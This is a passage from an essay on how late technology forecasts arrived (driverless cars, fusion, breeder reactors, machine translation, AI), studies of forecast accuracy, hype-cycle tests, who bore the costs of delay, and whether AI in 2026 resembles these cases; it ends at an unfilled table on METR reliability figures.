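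Uber and Lyft have come back as partners and are working with Baidu on its London tests. Uber thus kept a place in the business after it stopped developing the technology, but Ford and GM did not.

### How late they were

| Threshold | Promised for | Arrival | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can hail a car without a driver in some city | 2017, Google | October 2020, Waymo in Phoenix | 3 years |
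| The same in a dense city | 2019, General Motors | June 2024, Waymo in San Francisco | 5 years |
| The public can ride in a taxi without a steering wheel | 2021, Ford | September 2025, Amazon's Zoox in Las Vegas | 4 years |
| Most of a ride-hailing company's rides are driverless | 2021, Lyft | not yet | at least 5 years |
| A car drives itself anywhere a person could | 2017, Tesla | not yet | at least 9 years |

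These scores understate how far the companies fell short, because they count a promise as met once any company delivers the technology. Ford and GM never delivered what they promised, and their shareholders gained nothing from Waymo's success. Ford also promised large numbers of cars, while Zoox started with a small fleet. Nissan and BMW sell cars that assist the driver but none that can drive without one, so Nissan's promise is at least six years late and BMW's at least five.

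Tesla still has far fewer robotaxis than the million Musk predicted. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the federal road-safety agency opened an investigation of Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

Even Waymo, the most successful company, expected to be much bigger by now. In 2018 it announced plans to buy up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Its June 2026 recall, which probably covered most of its fleet, involved fewer than 4,000 vehicles.

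### Late success or continued failure

People who kept believing in driverless cars can say that Waymo has proved them right. When Argo closed in 2022, many observers wrongly concluded that the technology had failed. Four years later, the public can hail driverless cars in more than ten American cities, and the injury data are better than most promoters would have promised in 2016. On this view, the forecasters were wrong about the date by a few years but right about what mattered.

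Doubters can reply that the forecasters promised a change in how people travel, and that this has not happened. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. After 17 years of work, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year at its spring 2026 pace, or one mile in every 15,000. It still depends on remote staff, and a regulator has just withdrawn its permission to drive on freeways in its home state.

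The doubters were largely right about the promises as originally made. Only the easiest threshold was met within three years of its promised date, and anyone who had planned a career or a parking business around the others would have planned badly. Doubters who claimed that the technology would never work have a much weaker case. Urmson's answer of three years or thirty fits the record best, since the first part was off by about a year and the second runs to 2046.

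Whether driverless cars are close to wide use depends mostly on which growth rate continues. Waymo would have to grow about 150-fold to reach 1% of American driving. Its weekly rides grew tenfold in about two years, and at that rate it would reach 1% around 2031. At the 50% a year it last recorded in California, it would get there around 2039. Both rates could be misleading, because the faster one includes many launches in new cities and the slower one comes from a state where Waymo already had a large service. Both estimates also assume that the cars can return to the freeways.

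## How often technology forecasts come true on time

Fusion power, cheap nuclear electricity, breeder reactors, machine translation, human-level AI and driverless cars are famous forecasting failures because they missed their predicted dates, so they cannot show how often forecasts fail.

Six badly late technology forecasts are informative about how often forecasts fail only if they were picked at random. If experts make 1,000 forecasts, a historian looking for failures will easily find six whether 100 or 700 of the forecasts turn out badly late. If the six were picked at random, the chance that all of them would be badly late is one in a million if 10% of forecasts fail this way, and about 12% if 70% do.

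Memory also makes forecasts seem to fail more often than they do. People rarely care who predicted a technology once it works, so they might remember one in ten of the successful forecasts but half of the failed ones. If 70 of 100 forecasts came true on time, they would remember 7 successes and 15 failures, and conclude that about two thirds of forecasts fail when only 30% did.

Forecasters who score their own work may overstate their accuracy. Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, reports that he and his colleagues were right about 67% of the time, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78%. Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on examples, with optimists citing accurate forecasts and pessimists citing bad ones. A better estimate needs forecasts chosen without regard to whether they came true.

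### Studies that start from the forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?" By their ratings, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. The best-rated items included the widespread use of computers in business and home reception of satellite broadcasts. The worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

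About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, while no other field did better than about half. Albright attributes this to the steady trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing already had in 1967, which forecasters could extend. Nuclear reactors had no such trend, and their costs were about to rise several-fold.

Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, thinks they expected 90 to 95% of their main list to come true, although they wrote that their book does not try to predict the future. He notes their remark that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations odds of up to five to one in favour, or 83%, so they must have thought the items on the main list more likely than that. Hines,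 trying to be strict, judged that 49% of the 100 items had come true and that another 25% were close.

An older collection of forecasts had a similar average success rate, but computing was not the most predictable field. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, in *Forecasting and Management of Technology*, summarises a 1976 study by George Wise, who sorted forecasts into 18 areas of technology. The share that came true ranged from 18% in housing to 78% in new materials, with a median of 45%.

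The lowest and highest success rates come from two studies with very different methods. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checked when each predicted event happened. It found that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead were correct, but only 14% of longer ones, as reported in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). The 2018 paper also evaluated 81 forecasts about warfare in 2020. Kott and Perconti chose these themselves from books, articles and reports from 1991 to 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76.

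Kott and Perconti found the same divide as Albright. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors, communications and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and forecasts about physical ones, such as vehicles, guns and armour, averaged 0.65. Chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time, or about 3.5% of the time if half-true forecasts count as failures. Forecasts about weapons that fire at visible targets did worst, at 0.50.

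### Why one study found 14% and another 76%

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the forecast date. Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as entirely true if the technology existed in any advanced country by 2020, even if only as a fully tested prototype or in experimental use.

One of their 81 forecasts, from a 1996 report, was that drones would deliver weapons by 2020. The US used armed Predator drones in Afghanistan in October 2001. The first rule allows an error of 30% of the 24-year horizon, or 7.2 years, so the drones had to arrive between about 2013 and 2027. They came more than a decade too early, which makes the forecast wrong under the first rule, though it was right under the second.

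| Arrival of a technology forecast in 1996 for 2020 | Slip | Within 30% of the horizon | In existence by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | −19 years | wrong | right |
| 2015 | −5 years | right | right |
| 2024 | 4 years | right | wrong |
| 2035 | 15 years | wrong | wrong |

The 30% rule suits someone who needs to know when a technology will come, such as a company timing a product launch. But an army that fears meeting a new weapon in 2020 cares only whether the weapon exists by then. The rule is also much stricter for short forecasts. A two-year forecast must be right to within about seven months, while a 30-year forecast can be off by nine years. The longer forecasts therefore had more room for error, which makes the fall from 38% to 14% more striking.

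Other choices raised Kott and Perconti's score or made it harder to interpret. They left out vague forecasts, and some of those they kept were easy, such as "Computers will be widely used on the battlefield," which was already a safe prediction in 2000. They also removed the forecasters' hedges, so a statement that a technology might be possible if research went well became a statement that it would be available by 2020. Someone who had called it possible got full credit if it appeared and none if it did not, so the score cannot show whether the forecasters knew which of their predictions were doubtful. The judges worked for the army. Kott and Perconti held senior posts at its research laboratory and argue that such forecasts help managers decide what research to fund.

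The 14% is no more secure. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), whose author had worked on the study by Fye and colleagues, applied the same 30% rule to long-range forecasts from 16 documents, many of them about population, energy or the economy. The success rate was 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 37% beyond that, so accuracy did not fall as forecasts looked further ahead. Technology forecasts alone had a success rate of 37%. By one calculation, random guesses would have succeeded 21% of the time, but Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, did not find that calculation convincing.

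Mullins had 761 forecasts clear enough to check but could establish the outcome of only 435. The main analysis left out 12 of those, which were extreme misses, and 152 of the other 423 were successes. The success rate for all 761 would be about 20% if every forecast with an unknown outcome had failed, and about 63% if every one had succeeded.

Both teams also found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This does not rule out a general tendency toward optimism, because an error in years can be calculated only for events that have happened. Of Mullins's 58 expert forecasts in the analysis, 19 had come true, on average six years earlier than expected, which makes the experts look too cautious. The other 39 had no arrival date, so that average leaves them out. Only 10 of the 58 met the 30% rule, which is slightly worse than a random guess, though the difference could be due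 to chance.

Forecasts that extended past trends did much better, at 49% for numerical trends. Fye and colleagues had similarly found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

### Existing and being widely used

Under Kott and Perconti's rule, some of the famous late technologies would also count as successes. The French breeder Phénix ran from 1973, so a forecast that breeder reactors would be available by 1984 would have counted as entirely true, even though breeders have never been competitive. Machine translation would have counted as available by 1970, when the US Air Force installed Systran. Fusion power would still fail. Several of the late technologies worked in some form fairly early, but wide use at the promised cost came late or never.

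Few researchers have tested forecasts against that harder threshold. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, examined the "breakthrough technologies" picked by MIT's magazine *Technology Review*. Only four had sales above $10 billion, although some picks were recent and may yet grow. Eight technologies that the magazine had not picked had passed that mark, three of them with sales above $100 billion. TechCast, a forecasting project that asks experts when a technology will reach 30% adoption in industrialised countries, has had more encouraging results. Its own checks found average errors of one to three years for forecasts ten years ahead, according to Kott and Perconti.

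Expert forecasts tend to look more accurate under a looser test. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, report that judges in 2017 found 15 of 17 medical forecasts from 2001 either close to correct or right about the direction. Three breakthroughs also occurred that nobody on the panel had predicted. In another medical study, which Kott and Perconti cite, forecasters in 1981 predicted which of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within 30 years. They were right about 13, a result that coin tosses would match or beat about one time in twenty.

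### Technologies that came on time or early

In 1957 Lee de Forest, who had invented an early electronic amplifier, said that people would never travel to the Moon and back, regardless of future scientific advances. NASA's 1959 long-range plan put a crewed landing after 1970. In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to one before the end of the decade, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Kennedy's date was a target, not a forecast, and Congress paid to meet it, giving NASA more than 4% of the federal budget in 1966.

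The same agency's forecast was badly wrong when funding stopped. Two months after the Moon landing, a group led by Vice President Spiro Agnew sent President Nixon options that included landing people on Mars in the 1980s. Nixon did not fund them, and the Mars landing is now at least 37 years late. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the three billion letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. Many biologists doubted that it was feasible or worth the money. By late 1998, more than halfway through, the project had finished only about 6% of the sequence, and a reasonable observer could have predicted a long delay. But sequencing machines were improving quickly, and a private company had announced that it would finish first. The public project declared its work complete in April 2003, two years early and under budget.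 About 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches, was still missing, and researchers did not publish a truly complete sequence until 2022, 17 years after the original deadline.

Solar panels missed an early price target by decades, then got cheaper much faster than energy modellers expected. In 1975 the US government began a project to bring solar modules down to 50 cents per watt, in 1975 dollars, by the mid-1980s. Prices reached that level around 2010, about 25 years late. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but the actual fall was about 15% a year. Over ten years, a fall of 2.6% a year cuts the cost by 23%, while a fall of 15% a year cuts it by 80%. Modellers would have come much closer by extending the long-running fall in prices.

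These cases are just as selected as the late ones, since people remember them for beating their dates or their critics. They still show that a forecast can come true despite a poor record halfway through or doubt among experts. But they also have features that fusion and breeder reactors lacked. Apollo and the genome project each had to deliver something once, at almost any price, for a government that kept paying. Solar panels are small and are made in factories by the million, so manufacturers had many chances to improve them.

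### How little the old forecasts can teach

Open Philanthropy's attempt to learn from past forecasts ran into other problems besides vague wording and missing probabilities. Usually nobody had asked a comparison group to forecast the same events, so a score of 45% could reflect poor judgement about easy questions or good judgement about hard ones. The forecasters also had little reason to be accurate, because nobody planned to check their forecasts. The people who ran or funded the exercises did not score even the best-known ones.

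The scoring could be odd too. Mullins's study marked the 1975 forecast about deep-space antennas wrong because the antennas were already in place. It also marked wrong a 1978 forecast that 55.2% of Canadian women of working age would be in registered employment in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, but the share had reached 55% in 1985, too early to count as correct under the 30% rule.

Philip Tetlock's study of expert political judgement avoided most of these problems, but hardly any of its forecasts for ten years or more had come due when he published the results in 2005. According to Open Philanthropy's figures, experts' forecasts accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13% three to five years ahead. People often cite the study for a steeper decline, with accuracy falling to chance after five years. The results don't show how accurate forecasts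 are 20 years ahead, and the questions were mostly about elections, economies and wars, not inventions.

Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the Mullins study, judged that nobody should draw major conclusions from it. The other studies share many of its faults.

### The base rate

With those faults in mind, the studies support rough starting points for forecasts more than ten years ahead.

| What the forecast says | Kind of technology | Share that came true |
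|---|---|---|
| A working example will exist by the date | Computing, communications, sensors | about 80 to 87% |
| A working example will exist by the date | Most others | about 45 to 65% |
| It will arrive close to the date, neither much earlier nor much later | All | about 14 to 37% |
| It will be in wide use at the promised cost by the date | All | no reliable figure |

The finding that forecasts about information technology do better than others is the best supported, because Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti all found it in different sets of forecasts. The percentages could easily be wrong by 15 or 20 points, because they depend on a few lists, on judges' opinions, and on which forecasts were clear enough to score. The percentage in the last row should probably be lower than those in the first two, since a technology has to exist before people can use it widely.

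The 80% rate does not apply to every forecast about computers. Simon and Newell's forecasts of 1957 were about computers, as were the dated predictions of human-level AI that Armstrong and Sotala collected, yet every one that has clearly come due has failed or come late. Albright's explanation fits both the 80% rate and these failures. Computers were getting faster and cheaper at a steady rate, so forecasters could say roughly when a given amount of computing would be affordable. Forecasters in 1957 had no measured trend of this kind for machines' general ability. A forecast about AI deserves a starting probability near 80% only if it predicts what a system will be able to do by extending a trend that has already held for years. Some AI milestones have come sooner than the researchers surveyed since 2016 expected, which is one reason to take such trends seriously.

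Transformative AI is a harder case because its definition requires a change in the economy and society, not just a working system. If a forecast says AI will be able to do a certain job by 2035, a reader can look for a trend and start from the first row of the table. A forecast that AI will have transformed the economy by 2035 belongs in the last row, for which nobody has measured a rate.

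## What the waiting years were like and who lost or gained

A technology that misses its forecast date goes on taking up money and careers, and work on it usually produces something along the way. The table counts a technology as commercial once customers or institutions use it routinely. To count, breeder reactors have to compete with ordinary reactors, and human-level AI has to be able to do any work a person can.

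| Technology | First date forecast | Slip at the commercial threshold | Funding during the wait | What the field produced meanwhile | Who bore the losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion power | 1993–2003 (Rose, 1968) | at least 23 years | Deep American cuts in the mid-1990s, ITER from 2006, private money recently | Plasma physics, better tokamaks, laser ignition in 2022 | Taxpayers |
| Cheap nuclear electricity | 1970 (AEC, 1962) | none, but the promised price never came | American orders stopped after 1978 | About 100 working reactors | Electricity customers, taxpayers, shareholders, some bondholders |
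| Breeder reactors | 1970 (Japan, 1956) | at least 56 years | Continued for decades in most countries | A few reactors and a large stock of plutonium | Taxpayers |
| Machine translation | 1959 (Dostert, 1954) | 17 years | Collapsed in the US, continued elsewhere | Rough translations, weather reports, term lists | American taxpayers, on a small scale |
| Human-level AI | 1980 (Simon, 1960) | at least 46 years | Boom in the 1980s, then a slump of two decades | Expert systems, chess programs, speech recognition | Taxpayers, start-up investors, young researchers |
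| Driverless cars | 2017 (Google, 2012) | 3 years | Uber, Lyft, Ford and GM left; Waymo raised more | Driver assistance, taxis in some cities | Shareholders and other investors |

### How money, aims and methods changed

Funding rarely ended everywhere at once. American agencies almost stopped paying for machine translation after the ALPAC report, but Canada, Japan and the European Commission kept funding it.

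Membership figures support Nilsson and Hillis, who remembered the supposed AI winter of the 1970s as a time of growth. The historian Thomas Haigh reports in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, that SIGART, the AI group within the main American computing society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973, the year of Lighthill's critical review, to 3,500 by mid-1978. Membership measures interest, not funding, so a few famous laboratories may still have suffered. Haigh notes that people from those laboratories were the most likely to write memoirs.

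AI entered a slump in the late 1980s. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell until about 1999, and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. But AI funding in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

Budgets often followed events outside the laboratory. Fusion funding rose with the oil price, and machine translation funding rose with American worry about Soviet science. In the 1980s Americans worried about Japan and its Fifth Generation project. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who pioneered expert systems, warned that only massive public investment could stop Japan from overtaking the US in computing. He also cofounded three companies in the field, as Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* recounts.

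Most fields got through the wait by narrowing their aims. American fusion research became a science programme, and translation programs gave readers the gist of a text. Rodney Brooks, who took over MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, said that nobody talked any more about replicating the full range of human intelligence and that the field had retreated into specialised subproblems. Some of that specialised work succeeded commercially. By the early 2000s, millions of robotic vacuum cleaners made by a company that he and his students had founded were in use.

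Doug Lenat still pursued the large aim. From 1983, an industrial consortium gave his project, Cyc, 400 researchers and more than $500 million to write everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat expected this to take about 2,000 person-years, after which Cyc would learn the rest by reading. The project was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had thought impossible. Cyc now has 30 million rules, but it never became the self-improving system Lenat wanted.

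Several technologies worked but lost their market to substitutes. Breeder reactors generated electricity, but uranium stayed cheap enough to keep fueling ordinary reactors. Lisp machines ran AI programs well until cheaper workstations could do the same. The problem with expert systems was costly upkeep. Companies bought them to replace scarce experts, then had to hire other experts to maintain the rules. The computer maker DEC, whose savings from expert systems had made the technology famous, had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems by 1989, and few other companies could afford as many.

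In machine translation and AI, the eventual success came from people outside the mainstream. In the 1970s a group at IBM under Fred Jelinek worked on speech recognition, partly because the company wanted new uses for its mainframes. The group ignored grammar and used large amounts of text to estimate how likely each word was to follow another. Much of that text was 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had transcribed while fighting an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, though a mainframe took a night to process each sentence. IBM then applied its statistical methods to translation, and it did not call any of this work AI.

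Neural networks came back in much the same way. A leading 1983 AI textbook dismissed them in two sentences, and the researchers who revived them worked mostly outside the top AI departments. Fusion is a looser parallel, since lasers built for weapons research reached a gain above 1 before any tokamak did. The exceptions are ordinary fission reactors and driverless cars. The reactors succeeded with the designs utilities first bought, and Waymo grew out of the project that made the 2012 promise.

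### Tests of the hype cycle

People who believe in a late technology often describe disappointment as a stage it has to pass through. Gartner, a research and advisory company, charts this idea as the "hype cycle". After a breakthrough, expectations climb to a peak, fall into a "trough of disillusionment", and then rise slowly to a plateau where the technology is in productive use. Gartner says an innovation often takes three to five years to complete the cycle, and that some never do.

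Gartner has charted dozens of technologies on its hype cycle for decades, so researchers can check whether each one moves through the whole curve. The investor Michael Mullany did so in 2016 with 20 years of charts. *Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post, lists his conclusions, including that many technologies die out, that others make progress while getting little attention, and that major technologies went unnoticed even as they became mainstream.

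A 2024 column in The Economist extended Mullany's work and found that perhaps a fifth of the technologies went from innovation through excitement and disappointment to wide adoption. Many others came into wide use without going through that cycle. Of those that fell into the trough of disappointment, about six in ten never recovered. If recovery means reaching wide use, then about 50 of every 100 technologies fell into the trough, and 20 of those recovered while 30 did not.

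Other tests disagree about how common the pattern is. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, searched Gartner's databases for hype cycles and found inconsistencies with what Gartner had reported. But *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites a study of 151 technologies as evidence that most pass through all five stages before wide acceptance. That study, *Picking the ICT technology winners* by Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen, calculated several indices from Gartner's charts for 2008 to 2017.

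Gartner's charts are weak evidence for its curve. Its analysts decide where to place each technology, and the curve has only one shape, so a technology that stays on the charts will almost always appear to follow it. The Economist's figures have the same problem, and they may also count a technology as dead when Gartner only stopped listing it.

A fairer test would measure hype independently, and researchers have tried using news coverage, scientific publications and web searches to do so. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) found that such work had produced little experimental confirmation so far. Its own publication data matched the curve at least roughly, but covered only one technology, the organic light-emitting diodes used in screens.

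Of the six late technologies, machine translation and driverless cars come closest to Gartner's hype cycle. Breeder reactors depart from it because they never recovered, American fission because it was already in wide use when orders collapsed, and AI because it had at least two peaks before the present one. Even machine translation took more than 40 years to go from its first publicity to free use on the web, about ten times as long as the typical cycle. A field in the trough looks much the same whether or not it will recover, so an investor can't use the curve to predict which fields will.

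### Research money

People staked research money, complementary investments, careers and institutions on these technologies, and gave up alternatives to them. Of these, research has the best evidence of a return before the technology arrived.

*The impact of the UK's public investments in UKAEA fusion research* (Herr, Duke and colleagues, 2020) was a study for the government. Its main result, reported in UKAEA's *Government investment in fusion energy boosts British economy by £1.4 billion*, was that £346.7 million of funding for fusion research at the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA) between 2009 and 2019 brought a gain of £1.4 billion. That is about £4 for every £1, without a fusion plant to sell any electricity. The funding also supported about 36,900 job-years.

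The gain is gross value added, roughly the wages and profits that the work generated. Almost any public spending generates some, so it is more useful to compare fusion with other research. The UK government estimates that an average £100 million of public research raises private-sector productivity by £40 million a year after six years. At that rate, £346.7 million would bring in £139 million a year, or about £1.4 billion over ten years. The measures differ, so the close match is partly luck. Still, British fusion research seems to have returned about as much as ordinary research, which is respectable for a field with no product.

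Both the funders and the recipients had an interest in a high figure. The government cited the London Economics study in April 2025 when it announced an initial £20 million for a new fusion fund (London Economics, *Government announces new fusion investment, cites LE research*, 2025). A newer estimate, £4.3 billion of value added since 2009, comes from UKAEA and its ministry (UKAEA, *Our impact*).

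In other fields the return was people and methods, and nobody estimated its value in money. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, but work it had funded at Carnegie Mellon University became an important foundation for later self-driving research. The rule-based methods of expert systems survived under other names in business software and network security. The histories of breeder reactors list few by-products apart from plutonium.

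When companies pay for research, the gains can end up with a competitor, as Ford's shareholders found with Argo AI.

### Complementary investments

The best-documented losses are on cancelled American reactors. Utilities were buying the technology itself, so these were not strictly complementary investments. But they could pay off only if forecasts of fast demand growth and low construction costs also came true.

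The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) counts 100 reactors cancelled by the end of 1982, which made up 45% of the nuclear capacity that utilities had ordered. Utilities had spent about $10 billion on them, nearly 7% of what they had spent on building power plants since 1972. Most of the $10 billion went to the 72 reactors they cancelled from 1977 onwards. Publicly owned utilities had spent $4.2 billion of it on six reactors they were building. Utilities blamed about half of the cancellations at least partly on lower demand forecasts.

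State regulators then decided who paid. Suppose a utility had spent $100 million on a reactor. If the regulator allowed full recovery, customers repaid the money over several years, plus a return on the unpaid balance. If it allowed none, the utility could deduct the loss from its taxable income, so taxpayers bore about $50 million and investors the rest. Regulators most often put the bulk of the cost on customers and taxpayers, so the Washington bondholders who went unpaid in 1983 were unusual. According to *Nuclear plant cancellations* (1983), an article in *Energy*, customers and taxpayers had little or no control over the plans they paid for.

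The EIA's measure of loss is also useful for other complementary investments. It is the cash spent plus the cost of financing, penalties for breaking contracts and the cost of closing the site, minus what the owner can salvage. A Lisp machine had little salvage value once an ordinary workstation could do its job. Britain's separated plutonium has a negative salvage value, because the government must pay to guard it and then bury it. General-purpose assets kept much more of their value. IBM's mainframes and transcribed legal documents were useful for speech recognition, although the company had acquired them for other reasons.

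Some bets of this kind are still undecided. Nottinghamshire County Council expects the fusion plant planned at West Burton in England to be fully operational in the 2040s. It forecasts 1,500 jobs at the plant and 5,000 in a business park on the site, which together would equal an eighth of the district's current jobs. It is unclear how many of the 5,000 would come without a working plant.

### Alternatives given up

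Forgone alternatives are the hardest losses to document, because a project that never starts leaves no records. Nobody knows what the fusion designs dropped in favour of the tokamak would have achieved with more funding, or what neural networks would have achieved if AI departments had not neglected them for about two decades.

The loss from research budgets can be roughly estimated by assuming that the money would otherwise have earned an average return. At the UK government's current estimate, average research on the scale of Britain's £2.4 billion breeder programme would raise productivity by nearly £1 billion a year. This is only an order of magnitude, because it applies a modern figure to older and much larger spending. It also assumes that ministers would have chosen average research, but they might have backed a different reactor that failed.

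An alternative may also have needed something that did not exist yet. Neural networks, for example, needed large amounts of computing power and data, and they stayed marginal until the 2010s even though researchers had published an effective training method in 1986. More money in the 1970s might have brought their success forward by only a few years.

Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time as expert systems and allow a rare direct comparison. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed, had impressive prototypes, and were sold by start-ups with university connections. Databases became standard in business and made Oracle one of the world's most successful companies, while the market for expert-system software collapsed. An investor who backed expert systems in 1983 missed those gains but had little evidence at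 the time for choosing differently.

### Careers and institutions

Established AI researchers mostly kept their jobs after the boom of the 1980s. Haigh found no sign that universities dropped AI courses or that professors left in large numbers. Younger people were hurt more, because grants became harder to win and there were fewer openings for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Senator also points out in *Implications for AI Research* that a commercial bust affects research funding and the choice of research topics. No one knows how many people left AI or how they fared, so the largest part of the career loss has not been measured.

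Individual careers suggest that skills often transferred. Peter Hart worked on the Stanford Research Institute's robot until the military money ran out. He then became known for his work on expert systems, ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger and started his own company in 1983. Terry Winograd, whose program for discussing toy blocks was the most admired of the early 1970s, left AI and became a theorist of software design. But historians thought these people worth recording, and others may have done much worse.

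Believing an early forecast could also have damaged a career outside the field. In 1960, Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human work, and he expected scientists and executives to make up a smaller share of the working population. Someone who avoided scientific training because of this would have given up a career that could have lasted until about 2000.

### Leaving too early

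People who left a promising technology seldom know what they missed, whereas the losses of those who stayed with a failing one are on public record. GM, for example, left the driverless taxi business while Waymo was expanding. No one received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on AI from 1995 to 2010, when neural networks were slowly becoming useful.

The cancelled reactors are a less obvious case. In 1983 the EIA thought that finishing many of them would bring net benefits, mainly by replacing electricity from oil and natural gas. Another EIA study had just found that new nuclear plants would have a significant cost advantage over coal in only two regions of the country. Both can be true, because the owner of a half-built reactor has already spent much of the money and should count only the cost of finishing it. But the benefit depended on oil and gas staying expensive.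 Oil soon became cheap, so some of the utilities that cancelled may have been right, though for a reason they had not foreseen.

If four in ten technologies climb out of the trough, as the Economist's figures suggest, staying pays on average only when success would be worth at least about two and a half times the cost of waiting. A person or company must also back the version that wins. Someone who kept writing translation rules by hand from 1966 to 1990 was right that machine translation would arrive, but IBM's statistical methods made most of that work obsolete. If the chance of backing the right version is one half, the overall chance of success falls to 20%, and the reward has to be at least five times the cost.

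Abandoning a delayed technology does less harm when there is a way to come back to it. Uber, for example, returned to driverless cars as a partner. The US government lost trained people when it gave up on machine translation, but American readers could use the eventual systems as easily as anyone else. Ford and GM would find it harder to return as developers, because they closed the units that held their engineers' experience.

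## Whether AI in 2026 resembles the late technologies

Someone deciding whether to stay with a technology needs signs of delay that show before the forecast date has passed. The six cases suggest five:

- People took a narrow demonstration for a general ability, as newspapers did with the Russian translations of 1954.
- The technology worked in the laboratory but not at a competitive cost, as breeder reactors did.
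- Its reliability lagged far behind its average performance, as with driverless cars, which handled ordinary miles long before rare situations.
- A substitute improved faster, as ordinary workstations did when they replaced Lisp machines.
- The forecast date kept receding, as it did for fusion.

Each sign is weak evidence alone. Solar panels, for example, were too expensive for decades and still succeeded. Nobody has counted how often technologies that came on time showed the same signs, so we can't use a match with current AI to estimate the probability of delay.

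### Benchmarks and real work

METR rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR (2026) estimates that the task length at which models succeed half the time, which it calls the "time horizon", has doubled every 131 days since 2023.

These test tasks have clear goals and automatic checks, so they could mislead in the way the chosen sentences of 1954 did. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam compares them with records of real work that OpenAI and Google have published. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible requests, and about nine minutes inside Google. The models' benchmark scores imply task lengths 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

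Part of that gap arises because METR bases its task times on a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the particular field might finish up to ten times faster. A tenfold difference would still leave a factor of three or four to explain.

If both measures grew equally fast, even the whole 33-fold gap would matter little, because it is about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's rate. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real task length grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends predicted. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, though four months of data from one company are too little to show whether it will.

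The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a general explanation for such gaps in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. According to the summary in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they argue that the easier a task is to measure, the less it resembles professional work. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

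Current AI is much broader than the old demonstrations. Deep Blue could only play chess, while general-purpose models now write software, translate and do mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that in September 2026 an AI system seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions in mathematics. Formal validation could take several years. If the proof holds, it would be the best match yet for Simon and Newell's forecast of an important new theorem, 59 years after their deadline. Mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI, though, because mathematicians can check a proof without testing it in the world.

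### Revenue and cost

No fusion plant has sold electricity commercially, and breeder reactors never sold it at a competitive price. AI companies, by contrast, have paying customers, and their sales have grown faster than optimists expected. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualised revenue of $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, up from about $6.4 billion a year earlier. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that revenue at the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026.

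Revenue shows that customers want the product at its current price, but not whether that price covers the cost. If investors are paying part of the cost, a customer who builds a business on today's AI prices takes the same risk as the utilities that relied on the loss-making reactor prices of the 1960s.

Transformative AI also requires much more than commercial success. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on total output or employment, which is what he and most other forecasters expected. At the end of 2025, people used AI for about 5.7% of work tasks, which was above the typical forecast of 4% but left most work unchanged. AI has therefore succeeded commercially, where breeder reactors failed, but nobody can yet test whether it will cause the economic change that the definition requires.

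### Reliability

METR also publishes task lengths at 80% success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data file, as it stood in October 2026.

| Model | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
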